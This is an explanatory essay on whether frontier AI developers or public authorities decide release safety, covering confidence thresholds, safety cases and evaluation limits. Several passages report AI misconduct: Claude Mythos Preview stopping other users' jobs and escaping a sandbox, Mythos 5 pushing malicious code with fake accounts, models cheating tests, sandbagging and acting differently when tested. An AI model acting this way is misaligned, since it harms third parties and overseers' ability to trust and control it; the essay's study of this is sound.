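# Premarket approval and developer self-certification: who decides when a frontier AI model is safe enough to release

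## How a frontier model is released, and the five decisions involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Well-known families include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. People use the same model to write software, draft contracts and work through chemistry problems, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that users will do with it. Some of those uses are dangerous. For example, a model that helps an engineer find and repair a security flaw can also help an intruder find and exploit it. Today the developer usually judges whether its own model is safe enough to release, which is called self-certification. The main alternative is premarket approval, under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority has reviewed prescribed evidence and approved the release.

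### From training to release

The developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of numerical values, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as intended. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers start testing a model during training and continue afterwards. These tests, called evaluations, measure what the model can do or how it tends to behave. A developer might test for dangerous abilities by checking whether biology graduates get further with a plan for a pathogen when the model helps them. Developers often run such tests on a version without safeguards, because a refusal could hide an ability. They test conduct by looking for deception, sabotage or reckless shortcuts.

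If the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger protection, the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from the model less likely, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, screening requests with a second program, vetting users or guarding the weights against theft. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and explains the decision to release it.

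Deployment means putting a model to use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from models reserved for a company's own use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may take. The first stage is usually internal deployment, in which the developer uses its own model before, or without, releasing it to others. Employees have the model write code and run experiments, often with access to the company's own systems. Selected partners or testers then get limited access. The developer next offers a public service, either an app or an interface through which customers' software sends requests to the developer's servers. In both cases, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download.

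Few releases pass through every stage in that order. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI also planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes both cases. Releasing a model in stages gives protection only while the developer can enforce each stage's limits on access.

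### Which steps a developer can undo

A developer that hosts its model keeps a good deal of control after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Companies routinely retire old models, and once Anthropic retires one, requests to it fail. Developers sometimes share this control with the cloud companies that sell their models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they sell.

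Once someone has downloaded published weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new owner can train away the refusals, connect the model to other tools and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. Publication has benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. But it can't be reversed, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that developers offer a hosted version first, and publish the weights only if they are then confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

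Open models can be nearly as capable as closed ones. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use, but an attacker who has already obtained working attack code from it keeps the code. The reversible stages therefore reduce the harm from a mistaken judgement but do not eliminate it. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer who plans to publish them has to judge their safety correctly before release.

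### The five decisions

"Is it safe enough?" sounds like one question for one judge. In practice it breaks into five decisions:

1. Coverage: which models do the rules apply to?
2. Threshold: how much risk is acceptable, and how sure must the decision-maker be that the model stays below that level?
3. Evidence: which tests count, on which version of the model, and who runs them?
4. Verdict: does this model pass?
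5. Withdrawal: when must a released model come back, and who can order it?

A different body can make each of the five decisions. A legislature might define coverage by the amount of computing power used in training and leave the safety threshold to a regulator, while the developer runs the tests, an outside auditor gives the verdict and a ministry keeps the power to order a withdrawal. This split matters because the body that announces the verdict may have little real say. A regulator with a veto, for example, has limited power if it must apply a threshold that the company wrote, using tests that the company chose. The same is true of a developer that judges its own model when a public authority has set the standard and can order the model withdrawn soon after release.

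The decisions also depend on one another. If a model can be withdrawn quickly and completely, a mistaken decision to release it does less harm, and the decision-maker can accept weaker evidence. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the model cannot be withdrawn afterwards, so safety depends entirely on the judgement made before release.

### An example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates the five decisions. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic had a team test a new model for 24 hours before staff could use it in agentic tools, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the team ran about a dozen lines of testing in parallel, found no evidence that the model pursued coherent goals of its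 own against the company's wishes, and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February.

The 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviour. In the weeks that followed, staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other users' jobs. In a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic changed the training and reported no comparably severe misbehaviour in the final version, though the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The company says the check missed the behaviour because the tests did not put enough pressure on the model in long sessions of independent work,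 where the trouble later appeared.

A different finding, that Mythos Preview was extremely good at breaking into software, kept the model off the market. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to turn such flaws into complete attacks as a primary reason for the careful release. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a formal version of the test, which left out some of the browser's defences.

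Critics have accused Anthropic, which sells the model, of exaggerating, but the OpenBSD flaw was real enough for the maintainers to patch. Outside testers also found a large improvement. In their tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, although the simulation had no active defences. It failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox.

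On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Its main safeguard was to restrict access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block suspicious ones, since defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers.

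Anthropic itself decided which models its safety framework covered. The framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), contains the company's published rules for testing models and deciding on safeguards and release. It names four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for the model to commit high-stakes sabotage, and the automation of research. Skill at cyberattacks is not on the list. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the policy's requirements were not the reason for withholding Mythos Preview. The most important safety decision about the model was therefore discretionary, and Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

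Anthropic also set the threshold. Its policy contains no maximum probability of catastrophe. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not significantly raise the risk, but Anthropic declines to bind itself to its recommendations unconditionally if competitors do not follow them. The threshold for novel biological weapons shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. It covers models that "significantly help" capable groups. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, by making such groups more productive in general. It read the phrase as meaning something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, concluded that the model fell short of that, and said it would probably revise the wording. It revised the threshold on 26 May. The same company therefore wrote, interpreted and amended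 the standard, though its reading may well be the sensible one. Anthropic's board must approve amendments, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board's members.

Government organisations and the research groups METR and Epoch AI also tested the model, but Anthropic chose the testing programme and decided how much weight to give the results. It also admitted that it was running out of good evidence. The model solved every challenge in one standard set of hacking exercises on every attempt, so those exercises could no longer measure its hacking ability. To judge whether the model could automate research, the company relied most heavily on its own staff's experience that the model could not replace them, and it was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

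Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, give the final verdict on the company's periodic risk reports and the release plans that follow from them. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on updates about a single model, such as the one in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials, but no outside body had a vote.

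Anthropic had the least complete control over withdrawal. Within weeks of the launch, it was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview without permission. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic also wanted to raise the number of organisations with access to about 120, and that the White House objected. Officials worried about security, and reportedly also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. On 2 June, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations.

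Ten days later the government went further. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to two newer models. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the general public. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the order gave no specific details and that officials seemed to be reacting to a narrow method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It also said that it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

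*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco, kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government agreed. Anthropic had judged both models safe enough to release, but a government department that had not made that judgement had taken them off the market.

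Anthropic still releases its strongest public model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model. A safety verdict therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards and users, so the same weights can be judged safe to release to some users but not to others.

### Between self-certification and premarket approval

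Self-certification and premarket approval are two ends of a range. Under full self-certification, the developer makes all five decisions about its own models, and the April release of Mythos Preview came close to this. The practice is common. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, counts 11 other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under full premarket approval, a public authority decides which models need permission, how sure it must be that they are safe and what evidence it will accept, and no such model can be released until the authority approves it. The developer may still run most of the tests. Most arrangements now in force or under discussion fall between the two, and they differ in which of the five decisions they take away from the developer. Some laws require developers to publish their safety rules but still let them decide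 whether a model is safe enough to release. In other arrangements, such as the voluntary scheme described in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, the government may test models before release but cannot refuse them. Other proposals would bring in outside verifiers, or let a government block a particular release if it can show serious danger.

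## What a confidence threshold is, and why it matters who sets it

Two people can read the same test results and disagree about releasing a model because one accepts more risk or the other wants more proof. People discussing AI safety often obscure these differences by using "threshold" for three separate things.

Capability thresholds, such as the four in Anthropic's policy, concern what a model can do. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that the decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a stated amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. A confidence threshold is how sure the decision-maker must be, on the evidence, that the risk is below the risk threshold. For example, a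 decision-maker might set a risk threshold of one serious failure in 10,000 tasks and require 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is lower.

A model capable of explaining how to culture a dangerous virus may have crossed a capability threshold, but the risk can stay low if the model reliably refuses to help and only vetted laboratories can use it. A safe model can also fail to meet the confidence threshold because its developer ran too few tests to show that it is safe.

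The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions at the AI Action Summit, notes that none of these terms has a universally accepted definition. Some writers count the required safeguards as part of a capability threshold, while others treat them as the response to crossing it.

### What a clean test run can prove

A developer often has a run of tests with no failures and wants to know how low the true failure rate must be. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. At some rate the chance of a clean run drops to 5%, and anyone content with 95% confidence can rule out rates above that one. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the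 bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when n is large the bound is very close to 3/n. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the bound becomes about 4.6/n.

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

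### The example model

The example is an invented model that carries out routine computer tasks for customers. Its developer has run 3,000 trials and seen no serious failure, such as wiping a customer's records, so at 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Each task produces a $0.10 benefit, which the developer keeps as profit. Each serious failure costs $1,000. The developer bears $50 of that in refunds and lost business, and customers and bystanders bear the other $950.

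The developer breaks even at a failure rate of 0.10/50, or 1 in 500, where its expected loss from failures equals its profit. Society breaks even at 0.10/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The developer can be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, half its break-even rate, so it releases the model. A body that counts all the harm has to rule out any rate above 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, so it withholds the model and asks for ten times as much testing.

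Both calculations are correct. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and customers run 10 million tasks a day, the developer earns $1 million a day and pays $500,000 for its share of the failures, while everyone else loses $9.5 million. A liability law that made the developer pay the full cost of each failure would move its break-even point to 1 in 10,000 as well.

Changing the confidence threshold can change the verdict even if the risk threshold stays the same. At 99% confidence, 3,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1 in 650. That meets the developer's lenient limit of 1 in 500, so it still releases the model. At 99.9% confidence, the same trials rule out only rates above about 1 in 430, so the developer would have to keep testing.

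The stricter body has looked wiser so far only because customers got no more value than they paid for. Suppose the total gain is $2 a task, with $0.10 going to the developer and $1.90 to users. Society now breaks even at a failure rate of 2/1,000, or 1 in 500, the same as the developer. A regulator that ignores the users' gains and insists on 1 in 10,000 is too strict. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each task leaves society $1 better off on average, and keeping the model off the market costs society $10 million a day.

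| What the decision-maker counts | Gain per task | Cost per failure | Break-even failure rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Verdict after 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own gains and losses | $0.10 | $50 | 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | release |
| All the harm, but no gains to users | $0.10 | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | withhold |
| All the harm and all the gains | $2.00 | $1,000 | 1 in 500 | about 1,500 | release |

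When setting the threshold, a developer has a reason to disregard harm to others, while a regulator may have a reason to disregard benefits. This is because people will blame the regulator for a disaster it allowed but seldom notice the good a delayed product would have done.

### The burden of proof and the two errors

Three thousand trials without a failure do not show whether the example model fails more or less often than once in 10,000 tasks. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails more often would take at least two failures in 3,000 trials. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The model stays off the market if the developer must prove safety, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine, but goes on sale if the government must prove danger. Two countries could therefore adopt the same risk and confidence thresholds, read the same results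 and reach opposite verdicts.

The decision-maker can err by releasing an unsafe model or by withholding a safe one. With a fixed amount of evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose a body sets a limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks and has results from 30,000 trials. If it tolerates no failures, it will pass a model exactly at the limit only 5% of the time. But it will also withhold a model that fails half as often, once in 20,000 tasks, 78% of the time, because that model will usually fail at least once in 30,000 trials. If the body tolerates up to two failures, it will withhold the safer model only 19% of the time but pass the model at the limit 42% of the time.

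More evidence can reduce both error rates at once. With 300,000 trials and a tolerance of 21 failures, each rate falls to about 5%. Until that evidence exists, the decision-maker has to choose which error to risk more often, and the right choice depends on how bad each error would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The 3/n rule treats each trial as an independent random draw from the tasks users will bring. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model handles every version of a scenario the same way. The developer then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

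Tests may also differ from real use. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed the reckless behaviour that appeared later in long working sessions. More trials of the same kind would have tightened the statistical bound without revealing the problem.

Testing a model on a random sample of requests can also understate the risk from attackers. The sample may contain almost none of the wordings that get round the model's safeguards, but attackers search for those wordings, and others can copy one once it works. The failure rate could be one in a million for ordinary users and close to 100% for people who know such a wording.

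Some harms, such as mass-casualty attacks, are too rare to measure by counting how often they happen. To show that a model will help cause fewer than one such attack in a billion uses, the developer has to test whether the model does things that would make an attack easier, like giving useful advice on growing a pathogen, and estimate the risk from the results.

Other harms are too large to price. The break-even calculation treats one disaster costing $1 billion as equal to a million failures costing $1,000 each, although a society can absorb the small losses and might not recover from the disaster. The developer's share of a very large loss is also capped, because a bankrupt company can pay no more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because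 it handles unquantifiable harms badly.

The bound is a cautious figure, not a best estimate, even when its assumptions hold. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds in further decision calculations may backfire, and recommends using all the available information. After 3,000 trials without a failure, someone who had started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about one failure in 3,000 tasks. For the example model with a gain of $0.10 a task, that still means an expected harm of $0.33 a task, so the body that counts all the harm would withhold it. A long safe record from similar models could justify a lower estimate and reverse that decision, but the developer would have to persuade the body that the older models were similar enough.

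### Safety cases

A developer makes that kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the example model, the main claim might be that it fails less than once in 500 tasks when customers use it for routine office work. The argument would be that the test tasks resemble customers' tasks and that the trials are independent. The evidence would be the 3,000 results and records of how the developer chose the tasks. A reviewer can accept the results and still reject the claim, for instance because the developer tested only short tasks.

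Nuclear operators in Britain already write and own their safety cases, while the regulator's inspectors judge whether those cases are adequate. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out this division. The operator should identify what it is uncertain about and make assumptions cautious enough to reach the required confidence. More dangerous installations need more detailed cases.

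Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases for particular AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues question how well the method will work for AI. Engineers designed it for mature technical systems, and it is less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that its author never considered, so a case that looks thorough may reassure people more than it should.

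### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets limits by the severity of a failure:

| Severity of the failure | What it could do | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | cause physical distress, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
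| Hazardous | kill or seriously injure a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure came from a rough calculation. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per 10 million hours for all system faults combined. Checking every fault against a combined total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

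No manufacturer can confirm such a figure by flying, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each fail about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation is wrong if one fire or design error can disable both, so the FAA calls for specific studies of whether the failures are independent.

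The FAA also requires more than meeting the one-in-a-billion figure. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculation that meets the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Because some complex systems can't be tested exhaustively, the agency lets their manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined design process, with more rigour where a fault could do more damage.

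Nuclear regulators use numbers more loosely. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. British operators must also reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, so they must take further sensible precautions even if they meet a numerical limit.

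The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two numerical safety goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission adopted these goals in a policy statement, which does not bind plants as a regulation would. In 1998 its advisers proposed a further goal of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. One objection recorded by the NRC (2000) was that the agency's job was to protect the public, while the safety of the reactor itself was the operator's responsibility.

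The commission's new licensing rule for reactors, known as Part 53, gives applicants a larger part in setting the standard. An earlier draft would have turned the safety goals into limits for each plant. In 2024 comments, an NRC official said that paragraph was deleted because the commission had never meant the goals to apply to individual plants. The final rule still sets some fixed limits. In the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, the radiation dose at the edge of the site can't exceed 25 rem over two hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). But applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains, and must then show how the design protects the public. So even under a licensing authority, a company may write part of the standard it has to meet.

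### Whether AI can have such targets

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they specify directly how much risk is too much. The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably, whereas developers can at least test a model's capabilities. The paper therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, derive capability thresholds from them, and base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It also argues that regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that these should count more directly in release decisions if risk estimates improve.

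An invented example shows how one threshold leads to the other. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of an attack is then about 1% a year. If a government will accept an increase of one percentage point, the capability threshold is crossed when a model more than doubles each group's chance of success. A developer can look for signs of this by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. If the number of groups later rises to 20, the same model adds two percentage points and exceeds the government's limit, though its abilities have not changed. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds for often neglecting outside conditions such as the number and skill of attackers.

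Participants in the OECD discussions warned against copying the numbers used in aviation and nuclear power. The warning applies most strongly to deliberate misuse, because a terrorist group, unlike a metal part, will look for ways around a safety test. A numerical limit is already practical for routine failures like the example model's, since developers can count errors in trials and check the rate again after release. For a mass-casualty attack, a number would rest largely on expert guesses and could not settle a close case. Setting one would still be useful, because the decision-maker would have to say how much risk was acceptable before seeing the results.

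### How developers' criteria differ

Developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded frameworks against 65 criteria and gave OpenAI's 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. The same paper also criticises this definition as vague, because OpenAI does not apply it as a limit to particular risks. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

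Even an expert who wanted to supply the missing numbers would find little agreement on what they should be. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says it remains unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, acknowledges in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that companies differ in the risks they cover, how they expect harm to occur, and the thresholds they use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared eight companies with the EU's code of practice, which asks for measurable limits on each serious risk, and listed safety frameworks for only five of the companies.

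Ziosi and colleagues found that crossing a threshold could stop a release or further development at Meta, while at Anthropic and OpenAI each threshold called for stronger safeguards. Developers often left out a safety margin, an allowance for tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that fail. Without this margin, a model that scores just below a threshold passes even if the test's error is larger than the gap. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for every manufacturer.

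Many developers judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the world before such models existed, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. A model that looks harmless compared with a competitor's current model can look dangerous compared with human performance. Baselines that move with the technology also let risk build up unnoticed. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release met the standard.

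The frameworks also tend to treat each danger separately and include little about the total risk. If a model posed five independent risks of catastrophe, each just under a limit of 1% a year, it would pass all five tests, but the chance of at least one catastrophe within the year would be nearly 5%.

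## How much certainty tests and interpretability can give

Moving the release decision from a company to a regulator doesn't make the evidence about a model's safety any stronger. Both would rely on the same three kinds of evidence: tests of what the model does, the reasoning it writes out while it works, and interpretability, the study of the computations inside the model.

### Finding an ability and failing to find one

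If a model writes a working attack program even once during testing, the testers know it can. If it fails, they may have phrased the request badly, allowed too few attempts or left out a tool that a determined user would connect. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, its prompts and the tools it works with. A negative result therefore gives the decision-maker weaker evidence than a positive one, and it can become outdated months after release if a user thinks of a better method.

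The model may also have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers now check for this. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic (2025) included a sandbagging test in a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic also cautioned in that report about its capability tests: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best.

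High scores need checking too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one analysis tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. A model that cheats can pass without having the skill the test measures. Even a model that has the skill may be of little help to the people the decision-maker is worried about.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By 2025 the best models outscored experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had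 only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. With so few completions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The hypothetical government in the previous section set its limit at a doubling. This trial could not have shown whether the models exceeded that limit, so the government's decision would have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

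Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Because so few people had finished, the researchers later ran an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval again included no effect.

The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. This trial already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

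The trial also aged quickly. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the second half, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. When the results came out in February 2026, the newest model in the trial was six months old. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. A regulator that required a trial like this before every release would have to hold each model back for months or accept results from an older one.

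Computer-based studies are quicker than laboratory studies and can give different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But the participants did not have to do laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

### The UK institute's investigation of Mythos 5

The beginners' trial measured what a model can help people do. A decision-maker also needs to know what the model will do by itself, and in July 2026 UK AISI got some evidence on that by accident. It was testing models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, in 10 of which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment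 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its model Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, was responsible for nine of the 10.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

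Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the episode in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to this summary that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The more statements they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample they observed, even with 16 added statements. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm, so interviews alone would have misled a tester.

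The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each one, they gave the model a legitimate target and watched whether it went after somebody else.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
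| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but I wouldn't be the only reader to trust one zero more than the other.

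 GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models in the table may have scored better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they noticed they were being tested. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while later Claude models did this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which is right.

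Opus 5.5 attacked in none of the 100 scenarios. By the 3/n rule, that would put its attack rate below about 3% if the scenarios were a random sample of real work. But if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, that limit holds only for situations it takes to be tests.

A model may also decide that its surroundings are fake, which can make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Models do sometimes mistake real surroundings for fake ones. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

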